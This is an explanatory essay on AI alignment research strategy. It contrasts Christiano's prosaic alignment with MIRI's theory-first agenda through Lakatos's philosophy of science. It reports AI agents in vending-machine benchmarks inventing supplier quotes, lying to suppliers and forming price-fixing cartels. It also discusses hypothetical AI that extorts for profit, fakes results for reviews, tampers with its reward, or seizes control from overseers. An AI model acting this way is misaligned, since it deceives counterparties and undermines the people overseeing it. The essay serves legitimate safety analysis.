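# Prosaic alignment and theory-first research as rival ways of choosing problems in AI risk research

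## Background: research programmes, heuristics and the alignment problem

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to try to do what its designers or users want. It became a research field because several philosophers and computer scientists concluded that a system more capable than people, with different goals, could do irreversible harm. People who share that conclusion have disagreed about which problems to work on first.

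The disagreement took a definite form in 2016, when the researcher Paul Christiano proposed assuming that developers will build artificial general intelligence (AGI) with the methods they already use, and working on how to align such systems. He called a system of this kind "prosaic AGI" because building it would take no qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works, hence the term "prosaic alignment". Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, thought that researchers should first work out a solution in theory, often for an idealised system, before experimenting on real ones. Christiano later adopted a worst-case standard, rejecting any alignment method for which someone could tell a plausible story of catastrophic failure.

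All of these are rules for choosing problems. Comparing them requires separating what researchers believe about AI from how they decide what to work on. The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos supplied a way to do this in the late 1960s.

### The parties and what they agree on

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom, a philosopher, argued that the possible outcomes of superintelligence range so widely, from very good to catastrophic, that alignment research has to be done before superintelligence exists. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argues that any superintelligence derived from current methods will escape control and cause human extinction. MIRI is best known for agent foundations, mathematical research on idealised reasoning and goal-directed agents.

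Christiano came from theoretical computer science. According to Filan's (2021) introduction to an interview with him, he finished a doctorate in learning theory in 2017, then worked at OpenAI, where he came to run the language-model alignment team, and then moved to the Alignment Research Center (ARC). He founded ARC, a small non-profit, in 2021 and took up the worst-case standard there. "Camps" is therefore a loose word for the parties, since Christiano wrote the first rule and later practised another.

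Both sides hold that AI may come to exceed human abilities, that its goals may differ from ours, and that the result could be catastrophic. The best evidence of this agreement is *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano's reply to Yudkowsky's long list of reasons to expect disaster. Christiano begins by granting that powerful AI systems have "a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity", which he thinks is much more likely than humanity killing itself with destructive physical technologies. He also grants that such systems could plausibly exist soon, and that people may not agree about the danger until it is already substantial.

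MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* uses an example from the film *Fantasia* to explain why a system's goals might differ from ours. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom keeps fetching water after the cauldron is full, flooding the room. This requires no malice, because the broom is carrying out the task as Mickey set it, and that task left out most of what he cared about.

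*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) turns the worry into a chain of premises about systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic situation. The first premises are that people will have strong incentives to build such systems, and that it will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but look attractive to deploy. The rest are that some deployed systems will seek power with large effects (the suggested yardstick is more than a trillion dollars of damage), that some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity, and that this would be an existential catastrophe. Each premise is conditional on the ones before it, so two people can accept the structure and still assign very different probabilities to the premises. Christiano's "good chance" is a much weaker claim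 than Yudkowsky's prediction about current methods, but both accept the weaker claim, and it is enough to organise research around.

They also agree that a solution should keep working as AI systems become much more capable. Taylor et al. (2016) set this requirement in a machine-learning agenda that MIRI published. They called it unsatisfactory, in the long term, for a solution to depend on the system never learning some discoverable fact or never finding a particular strategy, and they cited Christiano when making this point.

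The meaning of "alignment" has shifted. In *AI alignment topics*, a document about research funding, Christiano used the word for building AI systems that "robustly advance human interests". A much narrower sense requires only that a system try to do what a user wants, so a system can be aligned in this sense and still make mistakes because it lacks skill or knowledge.

### How present systems learn

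A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers train it by adjusting those values until its outputs improve by some measure. Training usually starts with pretraining, in which developers run an enormous quantity of text through the model and measure how well it predicts what comes next. Nobody has to label the text, because the next word is the right answer. IBM's *What is LLM alignment?* traces these models' core knowledge and linguistic ability to this stage, and traces their risks to human nature and the way developers train them rather than to careless engineering. This is plausible because a model that has learnt to continue text can continue bad advice as well as good.

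Developers then train the model further. In supervised training, people supply inputs with correct answers, called labels. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output or takes an action, the training procedure assigns it a numerical reward instead of supplying a correct answer, and behaviour that earned a high reward becomes more likely. It is easy to specify a reward for winning a board game but harder to specify one for giving a helpful answer, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's judgements. In the common version, people compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns from those comparisons to predict which output a person would prefer, and developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second predicts people would prefer.

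RLHF therefore pushes a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Whether those outputs are also good depends on whether the raters can tell.

### Lakatos's research programmes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that Lakatos (1922–1974), who taught at the London School of Economics, was looking for a middle way between Karl Popper and Thomas Kuhn. Popper saw science as bold conjecture followed by refutation. Kuhn replied that scientists spend long stretches working inside an accepted framework, or paradigm, and that when results do not fit it, they blame their own lack of ingenuity rather than the framework. Lakatos thought Kuhn had described this behaviour correctly and wanted to show when it was rational.

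His unit of appraisal is the research programme, a series of theories that share a hard core and a plan for developing it. The hard core consists of the claims that members agree not to give up when a test fails. A protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses connects the core with observation. For example, an astronomer cannot predict what will be in the sky tonight from Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation alone, but must add the positions, masses and velocities of the planets. If the prediction fails, it follows only that at least one of the laws or added assumptions is false. The programme's negative heuristic is the instruction to look for the fault in the belt and leave the core alone.

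Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, gives an invented case from his lectures. A planet strays slightly from its predicted path. A Newtonian supposes that a small unseen planet is pulling on it, works out the orbit, and asks for a bigger telescope. The telescope finds no planet, so he suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust may be hiding it and sends a satellite to find the cloud. The satellite records no cloud, so he suggests that the theory behind its instruments may be wrong. He never doubts gravitation. Lakatos did not think this foolish, because each new explanation is also a new claim that can be tested.

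The positive heuristic is the part of a programme that tells members which problems to work on next and in what order. One might expect failed predictions to settle the order. Lakatos denied it, and his evidence was the sequence of models by which Newton built up his account of the solar system, set out in his essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*:

1. A fixed sun and a single planet, both of them points. In this model Newton derived the inverse-square law for Kepler's ellipse.
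2. Sun and planet revolving round their common centre of gravity, because Newton's own third law rules out a fixed sun.
3. Several planets, each attracted by the sun but not by one another.
4. Sun and planets as balls, because a point with mass would have infinite density. The mathematics was hard and, in Lakatos's telling, delayed the *Principia* by more than a decade.
5. Spinning balls, with their wobbles.
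6. Planets that also attract each other and so disturb each other's orbits.
7. Bulging planets.

Newton began "to look more anxiously at the facts" only around the sixth step, and the mismatches he found led him to the bulges. The second and fourth steps were forced by theoretical difficulties in the previous models, not by observation. Lakatos says Newton must have known that his first versions were false and could foresee most of the puzzles from the start. People call such versions "models" because their maker expects to replace them and knows more or less how.

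This account tidies the history. Lakatos notes that Hans Reichenbach attributed the delay of the *Principia* to a wrong figure for the earth's circumference, which made Newton's calculation disagree with observation. Lakatos was also open about writing history as it rationally ought to have gone. But the distinction between a plan and a list of anomalies does not depend on how Newton actually worked.

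Lakatos proposed a test, printed in Lakatos and Musgrave, for whether a research programme is making progress. A series of theories is theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts some novel fact, meaning one that earlier knowledge made improbable or even ruled out. It is empirically progressive if some of those predictions turn out true. A programme is progressive if it meets both conditions and degenerating otherwise. By this standard, someone who sees one white swan, announces that all swans are white, and then finds another white swan has made no progress. Edmond Halley met the standard when he used Newtonian mechanics and part of a comet's track to calculate correctly when and where the comet would return. Lakatos's standard example of degeneration was Marxism, whose adherents, he said, explained each failed prediction after the event.

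Lakatos required each step of a research programme to add content, but he required confirmation only now and then and set no deadline for it. Paul Feyerabend asked why one should not always wait a bit longer. Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, proposes a third state for programmes that cannot be tested because of outside circumstances, with fundamental physics as the main case. The label "stagnant" could apply to theoretical work on AI systems that nobody has yet built, but only where the obstacle is external, not where the theory has stopped producing new ideas.

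The test is also hard to apply to alignment because much of the theoretical work there clarifies a concept or proves a theorem and predicts no observation. Lakatos faced the same difficulty with Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of induction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he asked whether the problems the programme ended up solving were more or less interesting than the ones it started with. Carnap began with how facts can support a scientific theory and ended with technical papers on drawing coloured balls from an urn. In the extreme case, a programme solves only problems it created itself, and Lakatos counted that as degeneration however good the solutions were.

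### Two heuristics in one programme

Lakatos usually writes as though a programme had one positive heuristic. But he also advised keeping the heuristic separate from the hard core, because the heuristic is more flexible. He thought a programme that has begun to degenerate can sometimes recover if its members rethink the heuristic and leave the core unchanged.

One of Lakatos's own examples comes close to showing two plans for the same core. In 1815 the chemist William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Many measured weights were not, but Prout's followers blamed impure samples and tried for decades to purify the elements chemically. They assumed that chemical methods can separate any two pure elements. After 1910 Ernest Rutherford's school dropped that assumption, holding that two pure elements can behave identically in every chemical reaction and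 still be separated by physical methods. Lakatos complains that Prout's followers lacked the courage and imagination to try building centrifuges strong enough to do this. If some of them had tried while the rest continued with chemical purification, a single programme would have had two plans at once, and chemists could have compared the results. The example is imperfect because Lakatos thought that Rutherford's step also stretched the concept of a pure element and so changed the programme itself.

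Prosaic alignment and theory-first research fit this pattern. They share a hard core, the claim that capable systems with the wrong goals could cause a catastrophe. The protective belt consists of assumptions about how and how soon developers will train such systems, and which failures will appear first. Their rules for choosing problems are rival positive heuristics.

If MIRI's researchers treat it as settled that current methods cannot produce a safe superintelligence, the rivals may have different hard cores and so belong to two programmes. Lakatos considered it normal for a science to have rival programmes. But Christiano's career counts against this reading, because he seems to have changed heuristics within one programme. He adopted the assumption about current methods to choose problems, without claiming to know that it was true, and later changed his rule for choosing them while keeping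 the claims about danger.

Neither Christiano nor MIRI framed their disagreement in Lakatos's vocabulary. Applying it is a later interpretation, and it fits badly in places. The claim that AI could be catastrophic mostly gives people a reason to work on the problem, whereas Newton's core, combined with auxiliary hypotheses, lets astronomers calculate a planet's position. Nor did anyone formally agree to shield the claim about AI from refutation; people believe it with varying confidence and could change their minds. Alignment researchers are also trying to make something safe, while Newton was trying to explain something that already existed.

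People in the field use Kuhn's vocabulary instead. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a wiki page from a group that works on agent foundations, reports that people often describe both agent foundations and alignment as pre-paradigmatic, meaning that researchers have no agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. It adds that they largely agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems. This is roughly what one would expect of a programme with a common core but no common plan. But Kuhn's term describes only a lack of consensus, and gives researchers little help in choosing what to work on in the meantime. Lakatos expected rival lines of work to run side by side, and thought people could compare their results without waiting for agreement, though only with hindsight.

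## Assume current methods: Christiano's argument of 2016

Christiano set out the prosaic rule in a post dated 19 November 2016. Besides needing no new idea about intelligence, prosaic AGI as he defined it there can replicate human behaviour, and building it would turn up no "unknown unknowns". His case for working on such systems has four premises:

1. Developers might build AGI this way.
2. If they did it tomorrow, nobody would know how to align it.
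3. Building it would not necessarily teach them how.
4. Researchers already know enough about such systems to start work.

Christiano concluded that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. Some people had objected that researchers could deal with the problem when it arose, or that nobody could do meaningful work without knowing more about what powerful AI would look like. He replied that if AGI may be prosaic, researchers may already know what it will look like, and that if they can do nothing useful now, that is itself a reason to worry.

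"Prosaic" describes the ideas used to build a system and can apply to a system of any capability, including the superhuman systems Christiano had in mind. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an August 2019 interview, he described prosaic AI as "about as bad as things would have gotten" for alignment, because it means getting systems to work by a great deal of trial and error.

### Whether AGI could be prosaic

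Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI above 10% and knew of no convincing argument against it. He also thought the previous thirty years had shown that learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power do surprisingly well compared with approaches that require understanding how to think. He guessed that someone forced in 1990 to describe a concrete way AGI might work could easily have put 10–20% on the family of designs he was calling prosaic in 2016, or 20–40% if told to assume that AGI would be prosaic. These guesses are weak evidence because he made them knowing what had happened since 1990.

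A 10% chance makes a scenario worth studying, but isn't enough to justify making it a field's largest focus. Christiano argued that much of the work would carry over to other kinds of AGI, because those would probably use many of the same techniques. He was more guarded in 2019, when he told AI Impacts that aligning one algorithm is potentially a different problem from aligning another. His own work concerned systems that search for ways of behaving that work well in practice. If developers stopped building such systems, his solution might be totally useless, or it might share subproblems with the one they needed. He guessed that the overlap would be large, even with expert systems, which reason from hand-written rules.

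Others expect very little overlap. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* bases its case for the danger of AGI on human history instead. It argues that people can steer the world towards their goals, and that groups of them have tried to exterminate each other over tiny differences in those goals. Someone who reasons this way can accept that AGI is dangerous and still expect to learn almost nothing from today's commercial systems.

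Christiano's other argument was about timing. He guessed that an hour of alignment work is perhaps ten times more important if AI arrives within 15 years than if it arrives later, because if AI comes late, many more people will have worked on the problem and one more hour will add less. He also thought that early arrival made prosaic AGI much more likely, since there would be less time for anyone to find a new idea.

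Giving early arrival ten times the weight changes priorities a great deal. In 2021 Christiano told Filan that he saw a 5–10% chance that within ten years AI systems could do most of what people do, much faster. He put the chance at 25% within twenty years and 50% within forty. Suppose these figures imply a 15% chance within fifteen years. Early arrival then contributes 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 to the value of an hour's work, and late arrival contributes 0.85, so about 64% of the value comes from early arrival, even though its chance is only 15%.

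This kind of reasoning is sound if a researcher uses it sparingly. It can be sensible to assume that AI will come soon, or that alignment is solvable, because work matters most in those cases. But a researcher who combines many such assumptions ends up planning for only a small fraction of the possible outcomes.

### Why nobody would know how to align it

Christiano expected developers to train a superhuman prosaic system by reinforcement learning, because he thought that pushing other methods past human performance would take new ideas. Reinforcement learning needs a reward that developers can calculate. His example was a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a business run by software, whose owners have trained it to maximise profit. A capable enough DAO could beat human firms at making and selling widgets. It could also influence government policy, and extort or manipulate people,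 when that raised profits.

While the DAO is weak, this arrangement works tolerably well. The shareholders can collect the profits as long as they control the computers the DAO runs on and the signal that rewards it, and existing laws keep it in check. Both safeguards fail once the DAO is much more powerful than its owners and the police. Christiano complained more generally that people could use reinforcement learning only to optimise something concrete and easy to calculate, not to "interpret and implement human wishes".

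Christiano granted that researchers had many ideas for alignment, but said none was "shovel-ready", meaning that nobody knew how to write code for it, or even which experiments to run without further good ideas. By contrast, a programmer in 2016 who wanted to build more capable AI could write a reinforcement learning system and say, without being absurd, that it might become superhuman with enough computing power and fiddling.

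One reader objected that a system does not necessarily adopt reward as its goal. The reader argued that training uses rewards to change how a system thinks, so well-chosen rewards might produce a mind that carries out human wishes. Christiano agreed that a trained system need not be trying to get reward and need only have received a lot of it in training. But he said that nobody knew how to choose rewards that would have the right effect. The objection does not refute the premise, but it does make the DAO harder to predict. The system might pursue profit or something that merely accompanied profit during training, and its owners could not tell which from its earnings.

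People could also refuse to let such systems act on their own, or limit them enough to stay in control. Christiano worried that anyone who skimped on the limits would gain an economic advantage. If the systems were very powerful, a few defectors could overtake everyone who had kept to the limits. He thought humanity would probably cope, but with "a significant risk of trouble", which would grow if AI progress were surprisingly fast or the political situation were tense.

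In 2019 Christiano gave odds of about two to one that a non-trivial alignment problem exists, and warned that he would give different numbers if asked again. Those odds would only weakly support a prediction of disaster, but they are enough to justify working on alignment, because if it turned out to be easy, researchers who started early should be able to find a candidate solution quickly and move on.

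### Whether building it would teach anyone how

Developers who built prosaic AGI would learn that no new idea had been necessary, which Christiano thought would be surprising. They would also know which approach had worked, fill in many engineering details, and have a real system to experiment on. He estimated that this might let alignment researchers work several times more efficiently, but he did not expect it to take them from having no idea how to proceed to understanding the problem.

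Many machine-learning researchers disagree. Christiano told AI Impacts that they expect to try many things to get AI to do what people want, run into some problems, and probably solve them. He said that whether they are right is probably the most important question dividing optimists from pessimists. He also listed questions on which he expected better systems to provide evidence, such as whether a model would behave well only so that it could betray people later. He thought people would learn something from experience with these systems, but doubted that they would learn how to fix the problem that way.

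He explained the doubt to Filan by comparing an AI system to an employee who cares only about good performance reviews. Such an employee can do a lot of useful work. Suppose the manager reviews the work weekly, and one week the employee gets a high score by faking some numbers. The manager finds out the following week and starts judging work by how it looks a month later. The employee stops faking numbers because he expects to be caught. Lengthening the review period has so far fixed every failure the manager has seen.

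The employee still cares only about the review. The remaining danger is fraud that the manager could not detect within the longer period, or could not reverse after detecting it. In the extreme case, AI systems take control of the reviews. People who had patched each earlier problem would have a record of success but no experience of this one. Christiano added that developers might have many techniques that each seemed to help, but be unable to tell which ones fixed the underlying fault.

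The analogy shows why a run of successful repairs is weaker evidence than it seems. It does not establish that later failures will be of this kind, which Christiano called a complicated empirical question.

### Starting before the details are known

Researchers who start early may spend years on a design that nobody builds. Christiano thought this risk was small because alignment proposals depended only weakly on details such as a model's architecture or its optimisation method. Nobody yet had an approach that worked for even one setting of those details, so he thought it was premature to worry about whether a solution would transfer.

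He also put a limit on the cost. Take the worst case, in which each possible value of some unknown detail calls for a completely different approach to alignment, so that work on the wrong approach is worth nothing. Suppose there are four options, with probabilities of 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%. A researcher with one hour to spend should spend it on the 50% option, where it has an even chance of being useful. Had she known the answer in advance, the hour would certainly have been useful. Knowing therefore multiplies the expected value of her hour by 1/0.5 = 2. In general,

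speed-up from knowing ≤ 1 / (probability of the likeliest option).

One reader thought the formula should use the least likely option. He imagined a field that divides its effort among the options in proportion to their probabilities. If the 10% option turns out to be correct, only 10 of every 100 hours will have gone to it, and knowing in advance would have made the field ten times faster. Christiano replied that he meant the expected impact of the first extra hour, and that someone unlucky could have far less impact. The reader accepted this for a single person, but said a group would still work on each of the likelier approaches to reduce its risk.

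The two were measuring different things. Suppose each option would take 100 researcher-years to solve. A field that knows in advance which option it will need can be ready after 100 researcher-years of work. Without that knowledge, the same effort gives it a 50% chance of being ready, 300 researcher-years give it a 90% chance, and 400 make it certain. Not knowing therefore reduces the value of an extra hour of work by at most half, but quadruples the work needed to be ready whatever happens.

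The limit also depends on the researcher's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Someone in 2016 who gave 50% to game-playing agents and 10% to language models would have calculated a loss of at most a factor of two, then worked only on game-playing agents. Christiano guarded against this by claiming that the details most likely to matter are large architectural decisions, which offer few options. Even a factor of four is a modest loss if the alternative is to begin after AGI exists.

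### The charge that it cannot be done

Researchers at MIRI thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible and that safety required a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano answered that claims of impossibility are very hard to get right. To show that nobody can align prosaic AGI, one must show that every possible method fails, including those nobody has thought of, and a single working method would refute the claim. He compared it to claiming that nobody can break into a given computer system, and said that no argument for infeasibility was anywhere near rigorous enough.

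The claim that an AI is safe also covers every case, including every situation the system might encounter and every plan it might find. A security engineer who fails to prove that a system is unbreakable does not conclude that it is probably secure. Christiano's argument gives a good reason to doubt that alignment is impossible, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone will achieve it in time.

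Christiano drew on his experience with algorithms. He told AI Impacts that many randomly chosen algorithmic problems are impossible, but that many of the possible ones yield to a year of effort, and many of the rest to ten or a hundred. Factoring large numbers is an exception, because people have worked on it for a very long time and got gradually better. He gave at least a one-in-three chance that researchers would solve alignment on paper in advance, with no further engineering needed, and thought MIRI would put the chance close to zero. The analogy is strongest for clean mathematical problems. Christiano conceded that messier problems are more likely to need a lot of hard work, and alignment may well be messy.

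He also argued that if prosaic alignment is infeasible, it would be worth demonstrating this. Infeasibility would mean that nobody could catch up on alignment after building AGI, so avoiding catastrophe would depend on people coordinating. He thought AI researchers would probably need strong evidence before they seriously moved towards a different way of building AI. In 2019 he distinguished a mild version of the bad news, that no method works perfectly for arbitrarily sophisticated systems, from a severe one, that anything resembling existing techniques would kill everyone. The mild version would leave room for methods that nearly always work. Even in the severe case, he said, his pessimism would depend on whether the evidence could convince a broad group of people.

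Probably no one could give such a demonstration, because safe designs almost certainly exist among all possible programs. A more plausible problem is that finding one takes far longer than building an unsafe system, for many small reasons that no theorem would capture. Christiano's best answer is his more modest expectation that, if he tried the approach that seemed obvious to him and it failed, he would learn directly why and which parts of the problem were hard.

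### What "current methods" has meant

What "current methods" refers to depends on when the phrase is used. In 2016 it meant reinforcement learning on a simple reward, such as the score in a game. By 2021, when Christiano spoke to Filan, it meant language models pretrained on human text. In 2026 developers start from such a model and train it further by reinforcement learning, often on problems whose answers a program can check, as in mathematics. This produces agents that reason at length and act over many steps.

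If "current methods" means the latest methods at any given time, researchers can keep using the assumption as a rule for choosing problems as methods change. But the assumption is then hard to score as a prediction, because anyone who keeps substituting newer methods can never be wrong. A fair test has to use what the phrase meant in 2016.

In that sense, the assumption has held up well so far. Language models came with new architectures and much larger training runs, but Christiano had expected developers to fill in details such as architectures, optimisation strategies and auxiliary objectives. Developers built these systems without having to work out how thinking works, and they still cannot explain much of what happens inside them.

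Christiano was less accurate in expecting AI systems' ability to come mainly from reinforcement learning, since much of it came first from predicting human text. But his claim was about superhuman performance, and developers' heavy use of reinforcement learning in 2026 fits that fairly well.

### What pretraining on human text changed

In 2016 Christiano said that nobody could use reinforcement learning to interpret human wishes or to implement them. Pretraining has largely dealt with the problem of interpretation. A model that has learnt to predict human text can usually work out what a person means by an ordinary request, including much that they left unsaid.

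Beren (2023), in *My path to prosaic alignment and open questions*, builds an approach on this assumption. It connects known reinforcement learning algorithms to a language system that can interpret what people mean by a goal, and trains towards that interpretation. Beren thinks that reinforcement learning is extremely controllable when people can specify the goal well, and that most failures come from systems that aren't capable enough to achieve or understand the goal. Beren admits that the approach needs the language system's moral concepts to be highly reliable, and that it is unclear whether such training really instils values.

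This counts against Christiano's premise that building such systems would not make alignment more approachable. Work on capability produced the missing interpreter as a by-product of training on more text. The interpreter did not solve the whole problem, because a system can understand what people want and still do something else.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a 2026 test that comes close to the DAO of 2016. In this benchmark, created by Andon Labs, an AI agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year and tries to make as much money as possible. The agent handles stock, prices and negotiations with suppliers, some of them adversarial. Its score is its average result over five runs.

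TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, invented competitors' quotes when bargaining with suppliers. It also proposed or joined schemes to coordinate prices with rivals, and broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for a GPT model and one for Kimi. It once recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later moved towards similar coordination.

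The DAO's owners had trained it to make a profit from the start, whereas Andon Labs set the goal for a finished model that already knew about antitrust law, and this knowledge did not reliably restrain the model. This is some evidence that the gap Christiano described has moved from interpreting wishes to acting on them. The evidence is limited because no real customer lost money and the model may have treated the exercise as a game in which bluffing was acceptable.

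Christiano expected competition to undermine agreements to limit AI, and a test of Claude Opus 4.8 bears on that worry. Andon Labs reported in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) that the model joined price cartels less than its predecessors had, and found no instance of the deceptive or power-seeking tactics it had seen before. The model also earned less than its predecessors. If that pattern held in real markets, firms would have a reason to prefer worse-behaved systems. One model is too few to establish the pattern, and Opus 4.8 also did worse on a separate benchmark, Blueprint-Bench 2, so its better behavior may not explain its lower earnings.

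The improvement in Claude's behaviour evidently did not carry over to Anthropic's next model. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes how that model, Fable 5, lied to a supplier about a rival's lower quote and planned to turn a competitor into a dependent customer whose prices it could dictate. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

### The standing of the assumption in 2026

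Yann LeCun is the best-known dissenter. A pioneer of neural networks, he left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs, a company pursuing a different approach. He grants that language models are useful and have a market, but he told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that they will not lead to human-level intelligence. At Davos in January, he argued that language is easy, since systems can pass the bar exam and write code, yet nobody has domestic robots or fully self-driving cars (Fortune, 2026).

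LeCun proposes building world models, systems that predict the results of their actions and can use those predictions to plan. They would learn from video, audio and other noisy data as well as text. In April, he called the language-model approach essentially a dead end and complained that "literally hundreds of billions" of dollars had gone into an industry counting on it (Brown University, 2026).

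LeCun's complaint is good evidence for part of Christiano's case. Christiano needed only a chance above 10% that developers would reach AGI by current methods, and by 2026 the largest companies were betting on it. *Thoughts on the Feasibility of Prosaic AGI Alignment?* argues that if more computing power is enough to reach AGI, and companies can afford it, they will most likely build prosaic AGI unless another approach succeeds first. LeCun denies the first condition. Heavy investment does not refute him, but it makes Christiano's assumption a good guide to which systems people will deploy in the meantime.

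LeCun could also be right about language models and AGI could still be prosaic in Christiano's 2016 sense. Systems that learn to predict the effects of their actions, and plan with those predictions, existed before Christiano wrote. LeCun's programme might succeed by training such systems on more and richer data, which would require new engineering but perhaps no new idea about how intelligence works. The assumption that AGI will be prosaic would fail if the programme succeeded only because someone discovered such an idea.

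If world models succeed, the part of the 2016 problem that pretraining eased could return. *My AGI Threat Model* concerns agents that learn by reinforcement and plan ahead. Its author expects researchers to work mainly by trial and error, and some of them to try rewards as crude as a rising bank balance. Such an agent, trained mostly on video and sensor data, might understand less of what its owners meant than a language model does, and it would then be quite close to Christiano's DAO.

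## Theory first and the worst case: two further rules

MIRI wrote down its theory-first rule two years before Christiano's post on prosaic AGI. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* introduced the agenda on 23 December 2014. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued that when mistakes could be catastrophic, seeming to work is too little reason to be confident in a system. They argued that its builders also need to know why it should work, and that researchers can develop part of that knowledge before anyone has such a system.

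In his July 2015 essay *MIRI's Approach*, Nate Soares defended a way of finding gaps in understanding by imagining a computer with practically unlimited power. He argued that if nobody can say how to solve a problem even on that computer, nobody yet understands the problem.

### Why MIRI did not trust testing

Both texts use an experiment that Bird and Layzell published in 2002. They set out to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, by running a genetic algorithm. Such an algorithm repeatedly varies the best designs found so far. One resulting circuit used tracks on the circuit board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer, without using the capacitors that a human designer would have relied on. Soares points out that the researchers could have tested their algorithm at length on a simulated board without seeing this result, because they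 would not have thought to simulate radio reception.

But the experimenters found this out by running the search on real hardware. The case is a good reason to distrust simulated tests and doesn't directly support theory. MIRI's argument also needs the premise that an oscillator can fail harmlessly, while a superintelligent system might do irreversible damage the first time it finds a plan its programmers hadn't imagined.

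Soares and Fallenstein therefore asked for a formal understanding of exactly what problem the builders want a system to solve and why that particular system should solve it. Researchers can't explain why a particular system should work until someone has designed it, but they can start defining the problem at once. Soares and Fallenstein conceded that people have often built a working technology before they had a theory of it. They claimed only that in safety-critical applications certain theoretical insights have to come first.

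They also needed a reason to think that this work would not get done anyway. They limited the agenda to problems that people could make progress on immediately, that few others were studying, and that bore on alignment in particular. They left out program verification, which they considered crucial, because an active community was already working on it. They also chose problems that people could not safely hand over to an AI system. A capable automated engineer could improve computer vision even if its own vision was poor at first, whereas an AI with an incentive to deceive its programmers can't be trusted to design the safeguards against its own deception.

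### A computer the size of Jupiter

Soares looked for problems of this kind by making the task much easier and asking what people still wouldn't know how to do. Suppose a programmer has a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to the internet and to robotic factories. Nobody knows how to write a program that would make it fill the universe with as much diamond as possible, even if the programmer doesn't care what it takes apart to get the carbon.

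People do know how to write some programs of this sort. One example is a program that deals with an indestructible box, which shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. The program could treat every possible computer program, up to some size, as a hypothesis about what is going on inside the box. It would discard the hypotheses that conflicted with its observations and give more weight to the simpler ones that remained. Then it would choose the answers they predicted would score best. This is a simplified version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. It would be hopelessly slow on any real machine, but it shows that people know in principle how to solve the problem, and Soares says the same method covers roughly any reinforcement learning problem.

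The box has to be indestructible because the program chooses plans only by their predicted score. If it could open the box and change the scoring, that would probably be the highest-scoring plan.

The diamond problem has no box and no score, so the program has to look inside its own model of the world, find the carbon atoms and count how many are bonded as diamond. The program can run the hypotheses in the brute-force recipe to get predictions, but it can't pick out objects in them. It would also have to keep track of diamond after discovering that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons. Soares and Fallenstein call this problem ontology identification, where an ontology is the set of things that exist in a model.

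Soares thought such problems showed where basic ideas were missing, and he expected those ideas to be useful whatever design AGI eventually had. MIRI hoped to do relevant work this way without predicting what AI would look like.

### Testing the chess analogy

MIRI's favourite precedent is computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, and argued correctly that it must contain a hidden person. He also argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly by searching the tree of all legal games. *Unbounded analysis*, an article on MIRI's method, explains that the tree is finite because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture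 or a pawn move. No computer could search all of it, but the idea of a search tree gave programmers something to approximate. In 1997 the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

*Unbounded analysis* concludes that anyone who can't solve a problem with infinite computing power certainly can't solve it with less. This is true of programs, and almost trivial, because any program that runs on an ordinary computer will also run on an enormous one. But MIRI needs a claim about people, namely that builders who can't state a solution with unlimited computing power are not ready to make a practical one.

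Machine learning weakens that claim. Developers can write down a measure of success and a search procedure, and the search may find a program that nobody could have written. In 2015 nobody could have explained how to program even a computer the size of Jupiter to work out what a person means by an ordinary request. Pretraining on human text has since produced models that can usually do it.

Soares could reply that predicting text comes with a score, so it belongs with the problems that people already knew how to solve by brute force. Systems learned to understand requests because this helps with prediction. The disagreement is then over whether some score can always stand in for the real goal. Soares says in a footnote to *MIRI's Approach* that it can't, since correct behaviour in a highly intelligent system will not always reduce to maximising a reward that a much less intelligent supervisor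 controls. Christiano had the same worry about prosaic systems, and it is a better argument than the one from chess.

Chess also differs from alignment in that its rules define exactly what counts as winning. Poe therefore knew what a chess machine would have to achieve and was wrong only about whether a machine could achieve it. Alignment has no agreed definition of success, which makes theoretical work look more necessary but also makes a success like Shannon's paper look less likely. Another difference is that a chess program that plays badly does no harm. Even if Shannon's insight was indispensable, programmers could have discovered that by writing programs that lost, so the example can't show that theory has to come before practice when failure is dangerous.

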